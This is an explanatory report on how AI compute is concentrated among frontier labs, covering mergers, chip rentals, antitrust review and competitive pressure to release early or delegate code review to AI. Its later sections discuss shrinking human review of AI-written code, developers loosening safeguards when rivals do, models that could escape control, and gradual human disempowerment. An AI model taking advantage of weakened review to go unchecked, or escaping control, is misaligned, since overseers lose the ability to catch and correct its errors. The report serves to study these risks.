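OpenAI's figure is based on the electrical capacity it has disclosed for its data centres. Anthropic's relies heavily on a memo in which OpenAI told its investors how much capacity it thought Anthropic had. The ranges for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap so much that either could have been ahead.

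Together the five used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives a central estimate of 16 million operating worldwide, which would make the five's share 38%. If new chips take six months to install instead of three, only about 12 million were operating and the share was about half. The rest of the compute probably went to smaller developers, open-weight models, image and video generation, and systems that choose which posts and advertisements people see.

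Ownership looks quite different. OpenAI and Anthropic own very few chips and rent from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. Google owned about five million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world total, but its AI lab used less than half of those in operation. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), about 3.4 million were running, and half of them served Google Cloud, which rents chips to outside customers and runs Google's Gemini models for businesses. If DeepMind's models took 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the other half, their share was

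0.5 × 35% + 0.5 × 57% = 46%,

or about 1.6 million. Google has disclosed the even split between cloud and other uses, but the 35% and the 57% are largely guesses. Meta owned about 2.3 million, more than OpenAI was using, and roughly half of those in operation recommended content and advertisements.

Google could double its lab's compute by reassigning chips it already owns, though that would leave fewer for its cloud customers or its other products. OpenAI and Anthropic would have to find a company willing to sell them the extra compute.

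### Concentration through growth alone

Compute could become much more concentrated without any mergers. Epoch AI considers what would happen if OpenAI and Anthropic started with 20% of the world's AI compute and quadrupled it every year, while the world's total tripled. Their share after t years would be

20% × (4/3)^t,

which is 41% after two and a half years and 84% after five.

The growth rates are close to recent ones. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold in both 2024 and 2025, and the world's stock tripled in 2025. By November 2026, Anthropic's spending on compute was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. Spending and compute can grow at different rates, though. AI chips have typically become about 30% more cost-effective each year, but the price of renting them rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026.

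Growth at this pace can't last long. Once two developers use most of the world's chips, their compute can grow only as fast as total chip production. Spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, and it would have to more than double every year to keep the leaders' compute growing fourfold. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* predicts less concentration than the five-year projection, with the largest two or three developers reaching shares of 15 to 20% each. OpenAI had about 11% at the end of 2025 on the central estimates.

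### What two smaller labs gain by merging

Competing labs repeat one another's work. Suppose two labs each run 100 experiments a month, and 60 of them are the same. Together they pay for 200 experiments but run only 140 different ones. A merged lab could run 200 different experiments for the same money, or 43% more, although the extra 60 would probably be less promising than the ones both labs had chosen.

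A merger can also bring two followers up to the leader's scale. Take three labs with 4, 2 and 2 units of compute, and suppose that research speed rises with the square root of compute:

√4 = 2, √2 ≈ 1.41, √2 ≈ 1.41.

If the two smaller labs merge, they have 4 units of compute and a speed of 2, the same as the leader. Before the merger, each was 29% slower than the leader.

But diminishing returns also reduce the benefit, because the partners double their compute and gain only 41% in speed. They give up one of their two chances to make a breakthrough first, too. Whether the partners benefit overall depends on how much a small advantage in speed matters. The table assumes that each lab's chance of winning a commercial prize rises with some power of its speed.

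| A lab's chance of winning is proportional to | Smaller labs' combined chance if separate | Their chance if merged |
|---|---|---|
| its speed | 59% | 50% |
| the square of its speed | 50% | 50% |
| the fourth power of its speed | 33% | 50% |

Smaller labs do better together if a slightly faster lab nearly always wins, but better apart if luck plays a large part in who wins. The incentive to merge therefore depends on whether a lead in compute grows or copying erodes it.

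Automation strengthens the case for merging in this example. Under Cotra's formula, full automation makes research speed proportional to compute, so the merged lab is twice as fast as either partner was alone. Merging then neither helps nor hurts the partners if a lab's chances are proportional to its speed, and it helps them if those chances rise more than proportionally with speed.

The rising cost of staying at the frontier is another reason to expect fewer labs. In *The Intelligence Consolidation*, the blogger tmychow estimated that a frontier model in 2028 would need a data centre costing between $152 billion and $304 billion. The lower figure would have taken all of Microsoft's cash and a year of its free cash flow. The essay compares AI with chip manufacturing, where the number of companies able to make advanced chips fell from 26 in the early 2000s to three in 2020. The argument assumes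 that extra compute keeps producing better models. If progress came to depend more on particular research ideas, tmychow would expect several labs to survive in separate niches.

### Why labs stay apart

Investors in two fast-growing labs would find it hard to agree on what each is worth. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Suppose it had agreed at the start of that quarter to an equal merger with a lab that also had $9 billion in revenue and then didn't grow. By the end of the quarter, Anthropic's original owners would have held half of a company that got 77% of its revenue from Anthropic. If a lab's owners expect that kind of growth and a buyer doesn't, the owners will want more than today's price and the buyer will refuse to pay it.

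Some investors also prefer that the labs stay separate. tmychow lists venture capital firms that own stakes in five or more AI labs, including Sequoia Capital, which has backed both OpenAI and xAI. A fund that doesn't know which lab will win spreads its risk by investing in several, and a merger would leave it less diversified.

Cloud companies also have reasons to resist a merger. Amazon's Trainium chips probably made up about half of Anthropic's capacity at the end of 2025, measured by electricity, and Google's and Nvidia's chips made up the rest. OpenAI ran mostly on Nvidia chips from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. If the two merged, the new company would have contracts with competing suppliers and software tuned for different hardware. If it favoured one supplier, the others could lose one of their largest customers.

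A merger could also drive away researchers who dislike the new management. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to start a company with its own approach to safety, so a merger of those two labs would reunite people who had chosen to separate. If AI systems take over more of the research, losing staff will harm a merged company less, but for now it would have to keep the people who decide which ideas to try.

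### Ways to share chips without a merger

| Arrangement | What changes hands | Do the partners still compete? | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merger | Chips, staff, models and customers | No | Rarely, and at great cost |
| Renting from a rival | The use of chips | Yes | When the contract runs out or one side gives notice |
| Joint venture | Money and equipment for a shared project | Yes, outside the project | As the partners have agreed |
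| Hiring a team with a licence | Staff and the right to use technology | Often very little | Staff can leave, but the licence may continue |
| Government order | Chips, possibly staff | Not the labs that lose their chips | When the government or a court reverses it |

Renting has given developers access to more of their competitors' chips than any other arrangement so far. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent capacity in SpaceX's Colossus data centres near Memphis. SpaceX's share prospectus, quoted by Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, gives the fee as $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with a reduction in the first two months. Either side can cancel with 90 days' notice. If neither does, Anthropic will pay about $45 billion in total.

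Colossus 1 alone has about 280,000 H100-equivalents, which would have increased Anthropic's compute at the end of 2025 by about 24%. Under the square-root rule, that would make its research 11% faster if all its uses of compute grew in proportion. Anthropic also got part of the newer Colossus 2 site.

Google agreed to rent 110,000 chips from SpaceX for $920 million a month from October, and a start-up called Reflection AI signed a smaller deal for $150 million a month. Epoch AI assumes that Google's chips are recent Nvidia models worth about 280,000 H100-equivalents. With 730 hours in a month, the price is

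$920 million / (280,000 × 730) ≈ $4.50

per H100-equivalent for each hour. Meta's long-term cloud contracts probably cost $1.20 to $1.50 in 2025. Even the company that owns more AI compute than any other was apparently willing to pay a rival three times the going rate of a year earlier.

These rentals make research compute more concentrated by moving chips from SpaceX to Anthropic and Google, which have stronger models, though the rent also helps SpaceX keep competing. SpaceX's AI segment took in $2.6 billion in the second quarter, up 247% in a year, and nearly all of that came from renting out chips, according to The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030*. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the segment's operating loss was $1.26 billion, about half its first-quarter loss.

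The 90-day notice period makes the arrangement much less secure than a merger. SpaceX could take the chips back if it started to earn more from its own models than from the rent, which is also when Anthropic would find it hardest to get replacements. Anthropic could also leave once its new data centres open, and SpaceX would lose $15 billion a year in revenue.

In a joint venture, partners share the cost of something neither wants to pay for alone. Terafab, a chip-making project of SpaceX, Tesla and Intel, is meant to protect SpaceX from chip shortages. SpaceX's *S-1/A*, an amended prospectus from June 2026, says that SpaceX and Tesla had agreed only on a general framework and had not settled any specific projects, dates or spending.

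tmychow describes a more mature example from high-speed trading. Trading firms need the fastest possible link between exchanges in Chicago and New Jersey, and there are only a few good places for the microwave towers. Jane Street, Citadel Securities and others use one network, and Jump Trading and Virtu run another together. The firms share the towers and still compete on their trading methods. AI labs could share a data centre in the same way, but research compute is harder to share than a radio link, because an hour that one lab spends on an experiment isn't available to the other.

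Hiring a team can have much the same effect as buying a company. In 2024, Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection AI, a start-up that had been developing its own large models, including its co-founder Mustafa Suleyman. It also paid Inflection about $650 million, mostly for a licence to its technology. Inflection survived but stopped competing at the frontier. In 2025, Meta spent $15 billion on a deal with Scale AI, largely to hire its chief executive. These deals move people but not chips, so they will matter less if compute replaces researchers.

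A government could also order labs to pool their compute. In one of the two endings of the fictional AI 2027 scenario, the US president uses the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry, to shut down the most advanced projects of five trailing American companies. Most of their compute goes to the leading company, whose share of the world's AI compute rises from 20% to 50%. Under the square-root rule, its research would become √2.5 ≈ 1.6 times as fast, and it would have no domestic competitor left. The White House Accord of September 2026 includes no such order, but one would be the quickest way to concentrate compute because it would require no agreement between investors and no new chips.

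### Elon Musk's mergers

xAI is the clearest case of a frontier developer joining a larger company. In February 2026, SpaceX took over xAI in a deal that valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026). Semafor called these valuations "essentially, made up", because a group of shareholders that Musk controlled had set both. Because Musk controlled both companies, they also avoided haggling over the deal, which is the main obstacle to a merger between independent labs.

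The deal looks more like a rescue than an attempt to combine research. An xAI investor told IFR, a capital markets news service, that a company "reliant on consistent capital raises" would suddenly have plenty of money. A year earlier, xAI had taken over Musk's social network X, which had worrying debts. According to SpaceX's filing, the AI business made an operating loss of $6.4 billion on revenue of $3.2 billion in 2025, and spent another $12.7 billion on capital equipment. SpaceX's satellite internet business made an operating profit of $4.4 billion, which was not enough to cover even the AI business's operating loss, so the money SpaceX raised by selling shares to the public in June mattered too.

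SpaceX then bought Anysphere, Cursor's maker. In April, SpaceX had secured the right either to buy the company for $60 billion or to pay $10 billion to work with it, according to WTOP's *SpaceX buys AI coding startup Cursor for $60 billion* (2026). It signed the purchase on 16 June. Digital Today, a South Korean technology outlet, reported from the regulatory filing that SpaceX would pay entirely in shares, with the number depending on its average share price over seven trading days. Advisor Perspectives' *SpaceX Completes Its $60 Billion Cursor Acquisition* (2026) reported that the purchase took effect on 14 August.

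Cursor mainly brought customers to the deal, since many professional programmers used it and xAI had sold little to businesses. Cursor's team has also been developing models with SpaceX's AI researchers. The deal combined a trailing developer with a popular product and left the number of frontier developers unchanged.

Tesla may merge with SpaceX next. On 20 October, Musk said that the two companies were discussing a merger and that he had to stay out of the talks (Gerut 2026, *Elon Musk says Tesla and SpaceX are weighing a $3.5 trillion merger*). He argued that the companies could work together more closely on chip design, robotics and software if they merged (Rao and Hoffman 2026, *SpaceX and Tesla mega-merger under discussion*). By mid-November, the talks had advanced far enough that the companies might announce an agreement in December or early 2027, according to Bloomberg sources (Kitson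 2026, *Talks on possible merger between Tesla and SpaceX make progress*).

A combined Tesla and SpaceX could put AI into the cars and robots it makes, so the merger is relevant to whether a lead in AI carries over to other industries. It would have less effect on the balance between AI labs, unless the company used Tesla's money and chips to develop SpaceX's models.

None of these deals joined two independent frontier developers. Musk's record shows how an owner with several businesses can keep a struggling lab operating, but it is weak evidence about whether OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta would agree to merge.

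### What a bust might do

Rescues would become more common if AI revenue fell short of what developers have promised to spend. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (2026) that a collapse like those in the railway industry could let dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. In the depression that began in 1893, companies that ran about a quarter of America's railway track went bankrupt, and bankers such as J. P. Morgan combined many of them into larger systems.

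A bust would hurt a specialist AI developer more than a company with other businesses. Suppose a specialist has $40 billion in annual revenue and $36 billion in annual costs, most of them fixed by long contracts for compute. If revenue falls by 30% to $28 billion and costs stay the same, it loses $8 billion a year. A company with the same AI business and $100 billion in annual profits from elsewhere can bear that loss for years. It can also buy the specialist cheaply when nobody will lend to it. AI Now Institute's *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose* makes a similar argument about Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which can absorb losses on AI and also sell cloud computing to the developers they compete with.

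Anthropic's large compute commitments expose it to this risk, but the companies most likely to rescue it would be in trouble too. They own the data centres, and by 2026 their capital spending was taking up most of their operating profits. A bust would leave them with chips that nobody wanted to rent, and the lower prices would help newcomers. *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns*, an essay from Princeton's centre for technology policy (CITP), suggests that if the bubble bursts, open-weight models could also be left over for others to build on. But it is pessimistic about how widely the benefits would spread, because the conditions that spread them after past booms are missing.

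### A forecast of mergers, scored

One forum post, *AGI companies merging within next 2-3 years inevitable?*, predicted that the number of major AI companies might fall from about a dozen to two or three within two years. The post argued that scale decided everything and that competitors could copy any company's methods within 6 to 12 months. It suggested three possible groups: xAI with Meta; Anthropic with Google and Safe Superintelligence, a start-up founded in 2024; and OpenAI with Microsoft and Apple.

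This forecast may date from 2024, though people often treat it as a 2025 forecast. In one reply to it, 2027 to 2029 is three to five years away. Either way, the two-year deadline has passed or is close, and the central prediction looks wrong. None of the three groups merged, and at least five large developers were still competing in the United States in mid-2026. The title gives a longer horizon, so the prediction still has some time to come true.

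The post's prediction of joint ventures and other partnerships was more accurate. Anthropic rents chips from Google and SpaceX, and SpaceX absorbed xAI. The post was also right that the leaders would need enormous amounts of compute.

The replies identified what the forecast had missed. One pointed out that training gets cheaper over time, so a company that follows later can spend much less. If algorithms are as easy to copy as the post claimed, small developers can more easily survive on their own. The same reply noted that Nvidia seemed to limit how many chips any one company could buy, and a chip seller benefits from having many customers. Another argued that a lab successful enough to justify a $200 billion training system could probably finance it alone, while a less successful one would stop expanding. The first half of that argument describes Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026 fairly well,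 since investors gave them enough money to keep growing without a merger.

### How regulators review these deals

American law prohibits mergers that may substantially reduce competition. Companies must notify the government of large deals in advance and usually wait 30 days before completing them. The agencies must go to court to block a deal. Under guidelines from 2023, which Ferguson kept when he took over the Federal Trade Commission in 2025, the agencies presume that a merger is harmful if it raises the concentration index by more than 100 points, to above 1,800.

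Among the five developers in Epoch AI's table, the index for compute is about 2,200. A merger of Meta's and SpaceX's AI labs would add

2 × 16.3 × 10.0 = 326,

and a merger of OpenAI and Anthropic would add about 1,100. Either would be well past the threshold. Regulators would more likely measure sales, though, and on that measure a merger between Meta and SpaceX might look harmless, since neither sells much AI to businesses. The Cursor purchase depended on regulatory approval and closed within two months of signing, but Cursor's main business was selling a programming tool, not developing frontier models.

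The failing-firm defence could matter in a bust. It lets American courts allow a merger they would otherwise block if the target is about to go out of business and no other available buyer would harm competition less. A developer that couldn't pay for its compute might qualify, and Google or Microsoft might be the only companies with enough money to take on its contracts. This is one reason to worry about rules introduced only after a crash.

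Political attitudes also affect what regulators will challenge. *In AI, Bigger Firms Mean Faster Progress*, an opinion piece by Jamison (2026), criticises European regulators and the Biden administration for treating size itself as a threat, and praises the Trump administration for its "more evidence-based view". Jamison thinks the usual warning about a few dominant AI firms is mostly wrong. But a government that welcomes large companies won't necessarily approve every merger between them, and Ferguson has been openly suspicious of AI companies that ask for antitrust exemptions.

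Whether the European Union reviews a merger depends mainly on the companies' revenue. The main test requires combined worldwide revenue above €5 billion and EU revenue of at least €250 million for each of two companies. A merger between OpenAI and Anthropic would almost certainly meet this test, but the purchase of a promising lab with few customers would not. In 2024 the European Commission concluded that Microsoft's deal with Inflection was in substance a merger. Seven member states had asked it to investigate, but they withdrew their requests after the EU's highest court ruled that the Commission can't accept such requests from countries that lack the power to review the deal.

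Britain's Competition and Markets Authority has wider powers, because it can examine a deal that gives one company "material influence" over another, even without a majority of the shares. It treated the hiring of Inflection's team as a merger and cleared it, finding that Inflection had been a weak competitor. It decided that neither Amazon's nor Google's investment in Anthropic qualified for a full review. In 2025 it reached the same conclusion about Microsoft and OpenAI, because Microsoft had influence over OpenAI but hadn't gained control of it. Since January 2025, the authority has been able to review some purchases by very large companies when the buyer and the target don't compete.

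An ordinary contract to rent chips usually falls outside merger review in all three places, even if it moves as much compute as buying a small lab would. Laws against anticompetitive agreements still apply, but they matter less for a contract that either side can cancel within three months than they would for one that prevented SpaceX from renting to others or required it to stop developing its own models.

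### Access rules, separation and public compute

Merger review can stop a deal, but it can't give a small developer chips or protect the developer from a supplier that is also a competitor. Federal Trade Commission staff warned in January 2025 that partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers could expose a developer's sensitive information and make switching clouds expensive. Critics of the large cloud companies propose three further remedies.

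Access rules would require a cloud company to offer rival developers the same terms as its own lab. They would be easy to apply only when chips are plentiful. If Google has 100 chips to spare and DeepMind and Anthropic each want all of them, offering both the same terms wouldn't determine who gets them. A regulator could require an auction, but a high bid from DeepMind would only move money from one part of Google to another. Someone would therefore have to set a fixed share of capacity for outsiders.

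A separation rule would prohibit one company from running both a large cloud business and a frontier lab. Anthropic would then no longer depend on a supplier that competes for its customers. But DeepMind would lose cheap compute, one of its main advantages. It probably pays less than half as much for compute as a lab that rents Nvidia chips, because it uses Google's own chips and doesn't pay a cloud company's profit margin. A separated DeepMind might be a weaker competitor to OpenAI and Anthropic, so the rule could make the cloud market fairer but the market for models more concentrated.

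The third proposal is public compute, which governments would own or pay for and make available to researchers and smaller companies. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for AI "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each. If the chips were H100s, one site would have about 6% of the compute that OpenAI was using at the end of that year, though newer chips would make that share several times larger. That is enough to test new ideas and train useful open-weight models, but not to keep pace with a developer whose compute quadruples every year. A government that tried to keep pace would have to decide which lab should get most of the chips.

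## Does competition reward early release and delegation to AI?

A developer with fewer chips than its rivals can still get ahead by taking less care. It can release a model before it finishes testing, or use AI-written work that no person has checked. Both shortcuts save time but add risk, some of which falls on other people. How strongly competition rewards these shortcuts depends on what a firm gains by being early and how much of any damage it has to pay for.

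### When it pays to release too soon

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that each have a new AI technology and don't know whether it is safe. A firm can release in the first period, or test privately and decide in the second whether to release. Private tests may miss a danger that release would always reveal. A firm whose technology proves unsafe pays for part of the harm and withdraws the product.

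Choi and colleagues assume that a firm that releases alone in the first period keeps more than half of the market if its rival enters later. They justify this first-mover advantage with the data that users generate, the software feedback loop and the difficulty of switching suppliers.

Suppose a safe technology earns $1 billion a period, an unsafe one costs its owner $4.5 billion in liability, and each technology has a 20% chance of being unsafe. A firm that releases alone in the first period can expect to make

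0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 4.5 = −$0.1 billion

in that period. If private tests catch every danger, the two firms together do best by waiting, since testing tells them the same thing without the loss. But a firm that goes first also gains market share later if both technologies are safe. With a correlation of 0.5 between the two risks, the chance of that is 72%. If the early firm keeps a share k of the market, being first is worth 0.72 × (k − 0.5) billion dollars.

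| Share the early firm keeps | Value of being first | What the firms do |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | $36 million | Both wait |
| 60% | $72 million | Both wait or both release early |
| 70% | $144 million | Both release early |

At 70%, being first is worth more than the $100 million loss, so each firm releases early whatever the other does. Both end up $50 million worse off than if both had waited. At 60%, a firm would rather wait if its rival waits. But if the rival releases, the two split the first-period market and its expected loss, so releasing is worth it because it costs only $50 million. Choi and colleagues call this a race driven by FOMO, the fear of missing out.

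Similar technologies make a race more likely. Firms compete in the second period only if both products are safe, which happens more often when the products share flaws and strengths. If the early firm keeps 63% of the market, being first is worth $83 million when the risks are independent and $104 million when they are identical, which is enough to start a race. AI developers that train similar models on similar data are closer to having identical risks.

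### When firms wait for a rival to go first

Competition can also make firms too slow. Suppose the two technologies are so alike that either both are safe or both are unsafe, with a 25% chance that they are unsafe. Suppose also that private tests catch only three-quarters of dangers, an early firm keeps 55% of the market, and the other figures stay the same.

If one firm releases first, it can expect to make about $38 million over the two periods. Its rival learns for free whether the technology is safe and makes about $338 million. If both wait, each makes about $129 million. Neither firm therefore wants to go first, although together they would make $375 million if one did, compared with $258 million if both wait.

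In the cases that Choi and colleagues work out, a race is most likely when the danger is moderate and being first is valuable. As the danger grows, firms first start to wait for each other, and eventually neither wants to release early even if they decide together. Firms would then hold back by themselves in the cases that worry people most, where a release could be catastrophic, provided they expect to pay for the damage.

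That proviso matters a great deal. For a single firm, Choi and colleagues find that the right level of liability is

L = D / (1 + C),

where D is the total harm from an unsafe technology and C is what consumers gain from a safe one for each dollar of the firm's profit. If the harm is $100 billion and consumers gain $3 for every dollar of profit, the firm should pay $25 billion. Making it pay the full $100 billion would make it too cautious, because it ignores most of the benefits of release. With two firms, the right liability still leaves each wanting to beat the other, so Choi and colleagues suggest that direct regulation may be necessary.

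Their results also depend on a firm being able to withdraw an unsafe product before it does more harm. A firm cannot withdraw an open-weight model once it is released, so releasing one too early is more dangerous than the results suggest. But the first-mover advantage may be smaller than they assume, since the leading AI developer has changed often and customers have switched suppliers. A strong software feedback loop would make this advantage larger.

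### A race between paired players

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave under this kind of pressure. The study recruited 471 people through the online platform Prolific, and its main analysis covers 338 of them. Each player ran an imaginary company that competed against one other player's. Each round, both players chose between a safe step, which moved them forward by 1, and an unsafe step, which moved them forward by 1.5 and earned more straight away. After five rounds, each further round had a 20% chance of ending the race.

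The player who got furthest won 100 points, worth £2. But a winner who had taken unsafe steps could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose with the share of unsafe steps, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

Players frequently took unsafe steps even when the maximum risk was 90%, which made unsafe play a poor bet. In a race of the expected length, nine rounds, a player who took only unsafe steps against a cautious rival would collect about 122 points but have only a 10% chance of keeping them, for an average of 12. Two players who took only safe steps would average 59 each.

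Fernández Domingos and Han's preregistered predictions failed. Players were no more careful at 90% than at 60%, and their general appetite for risk, measured in a separate task, didn't predict their choices. Judging by the test statistics, players in the 10% group, which the researchers added later, took more unsafe steps than those in the other two groups, but a figure caption gives the opposite direction.

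The researchers then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was that players copied each other. In one analysis, the odds of an unsafe step were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just taken one. This effect is uncertain, because it was much smaller and only borderline significant in another analysis that allowed for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout.

The evidence that falling behind is associated with riskier play is even weaker, although Fernández Domingos and Han mention falling behind in their title. Players who were behind played unsafely more often in some situations, mainly when both players had just played safe, but this result was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. In a simpler analysis, players who were ahead took slightly more risks.

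The game also differs greatly from a decision at an AI company. Players risked a few pounds of their own winnings, while a developer's mistake can hurt people who never agreed to the risk. Every player had a rival, so the experiment can't show how much more carefully people would have played alone. Still, it makes plausible the idea that one firm's shortcut encourages others to copy it, even when the likely gain doesn't justify the risk.

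Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts in several rounds in late 2025. On average, the experts gave a 16.6% chance that competition between AI developers or states would lead to a catastrophe within five years, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, if organisations carried on as they were. The average fell below 10% if practical safety measures were in place. These are expert judgements that nobody can yet check against what happened.

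### What developers have promised and what they have done

Some developers have said in writing that they may relax their safeguards if a competitor does. Since April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, has allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, to announce the adjustment, and to check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall danger.

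Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 contained a similar clause in a footnote. In February 2026 the company went further and replaced the policy with one that separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead.

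The reasoning behind these clauses is sound for some dangers. If criminals can already use a rival's unprotected model to write malicious software, a second such model gives them little extra help. But the reasoning fails for accidents, because a rival's careless release doesn't make a developer's own model any less likely to malfunction or escape control. And if every developer has such a clause, the least careful one can lower the standard for all of them. The clauses allow the companies to weaken their safeguards, but they aren't evidence that the companies have done so.

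AI companies have changed their release dates in response to rivals. In the summer of 2022, Anthropic had a working version of Claude but held it back, partly to avoid starting a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic released Claude in March 2023. Google had also kept its chatbot in-house, then announced Bard about ten weeks after ChatGPT's release. When DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI would "pull up some releases".

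Testing time has shrunk too, according to press reports. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that OpenAI had compressed safety tests of GPT-4o into about a week to meet a launch date. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that outside testers and staff had days to assess new OpenAI models, down from months. OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient. Faster tests can be just as thorough, so the reports are stronger evidence of schedule pressure than of reduced safety.

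Developers have also delayed releases. In July 2025, OpenAI postponed its first open-weight model in years to run more safety tests, then released it a few weeks later. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from general release in 2026, though it could do so partly because it had other strong models to sell. Unannounced delays don't appear in the record, so nobody can use these cases to estimate how often competition leads companies to release early.

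### The slowest step

Inside a firm, the same pressure applies to the people who check AI's work. Suppose an AI system prepares ten changes to a program every hour and a person can check two. If the firm checks every change, it releases only two an hour, however fast the AI gets, whereas it could release all ten by checking one in five.

The price is more mistakes. Suppose 5% of changes are faulty and a reviewer catches 80% of the faults in the work they see. Over 100 hours, one reviewer gives these results:

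| Share of changes that a person checks | Changes released | Faults that get through |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 200 | 2 |
| 50% | 400 | 12 |
| 20% | 1,000 | 42 |

If each change is worth $100 to the firm, checking one change in five instead of every change adds $80,000 in value and 40 faults. The firm profits from this if each fault costs it less than $2,000. Suppose each fault does $10,000 of damage, of which the firm bears $1,500 and its customers bear the rest. The firm then gains $20,000 by checking less, while the total damage rises by $400,000.

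The firm could hire four more reviewers instead, but AI output can grow faster than a firm can find people who understand its code, and rivals can gain ground while changes wait for review. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, found signs that review was falling behind in leading open-source AI projects, where people were producing more code and writing fewer review comments per line. They also quote OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

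Other studies of programming report similar results. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites figures from Faros AI, a company that sells tools for measuring programmers' work. Teams that used AI heavily completed 98% more pull requests (proposed changes to a program), but review took 91% longer. In the open-source projects that *On Autopilot?* (2026) examines, most pull requests that people made with AI were closed without explicit review. Developers interviewed for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) suggested that the growing volume was pushing them to use AI for review as well.

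### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one mid-sized business-software firm from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the firm's technology chief set a goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests per engineer within a year.

By the tenth month, the average had risen from 21.2 to 44.3 a month, a 2.09-fold increase. He and colleagues link about a 1.5-fold increase to each developer's own use of AI, by comparing developers with themselves before they adopted it and with their coworkers in the same month. The rest of the increase occurred among all developers at once in early 2026, and AI may or may not have caused it.

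The number of pull requests at the company grew 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. The share that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%, and human reviewers still approved about half of all pull requests without comment.

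On those shares, about 11 of every 100 changes in early 2025 had no human review. By April 2026, there were 310 changes for every 100 in early 2025, and about 99 of the 310 had no human review. The number with no human review grew ninefold, while the number that people commented on rose from roughly 39 to 65.

Code quality didn't drop sharply. Developers later reversed about the same share of changes as before, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Much of the old review may have caught few problems, in which case the firm was right to save people's time. Or the damage may take longer to appear. The study's measures miss security holes, breakdowns and code that becomes harder to maintain, as He and colleagues point out.

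The firm also had unusually good conditions, including no limit on what developers could spend on AI. Over nine months, monthly spending on one coding tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer. AI reviewers use compute, so a firm with plenty of it can replace more of its human reviewers as well as delegate more of the work of writing code. Delegation may therefore help firms with more compute most, unless cheap models are good enough at review.

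### When everyone relies on AI because everyone else does

Relying on AI for years may leave a firm with no one able to check changes, whereas skipping a check affects only one change. *Cognitive Debt* (Meng, 2026) presents a preliminary model of this danger for individual workers. Each worker produces more by handing more thinking to AI, but practises less and gradually loses the ability to work without it. Workers who produce less than average face a penalty, such as lower wages.

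The same logic can apply to firms that lose customers when they fall behind. Suppose a firm produces 100 units with moderate use of AI and 120 with heavy use, but heavy use erodes skills and later loses the firm 25 units. The firm also loses half a unit of profit for each unit it falls below the industry average.

If other firms use AI moderately, a firm gets 100 by doing the same and 120 − 25 = 95 by using it heavily, so it has no reason to switch. If the others use AI heavily, the average is 120, so a moderate user gets 100 − 0.5 × 20 = 90 and a heavy user still gets 95. Every firm then uses AI heavily, and each is worse off than if all had used it moderately. As with early release in the model by Choi and colleagues, each firm's best choice depends on what it expects the others to do.

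Periods without failures make things worse in Meng's model, because people judge the danger by how often failures have happened. Suppose a firm starts by putting the chance of a serious AI failure at 10% a month, and lowers its estimate by a tenth after every month without one. After a year without a failure, its estimate is 2.8%, but the true risk has risen because fewer people can now spot an error. When a failure happens, firms under pressure to keep up output fix it with more AI.

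If most firms rely on the same few AI systems, one flaw can affect them all at once, so Meng models the chance of a crisis as rising with concentration in the AI market, measured by the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. The paper does not measure how fast skills decay or how large these effects are. Firms could avoid some of the problem by having a few people keep practicing those skills.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, extends the worry to society as a whole. It argues that companies serve people partly because they need workers and customers, and governments do so partly because they need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Competition pushes each institution to replace people wherever AI is cheaper or faster, and people lose a little bargaining power each time. A government that raised most of its revenue from AI companies, for example, would have less reason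 to keep its citizens healthy and well educated.

These losses could reinforce each other. Companies that no longer need many workers could use their wealth to influence laws, and a government that depends on those companies would have less reason to resist. This could happen without any AI system rebelling or anyone wanting the result. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that individual restraint would stop the process, because an institution that refused to delegate to AI would fall behind those that delegated.

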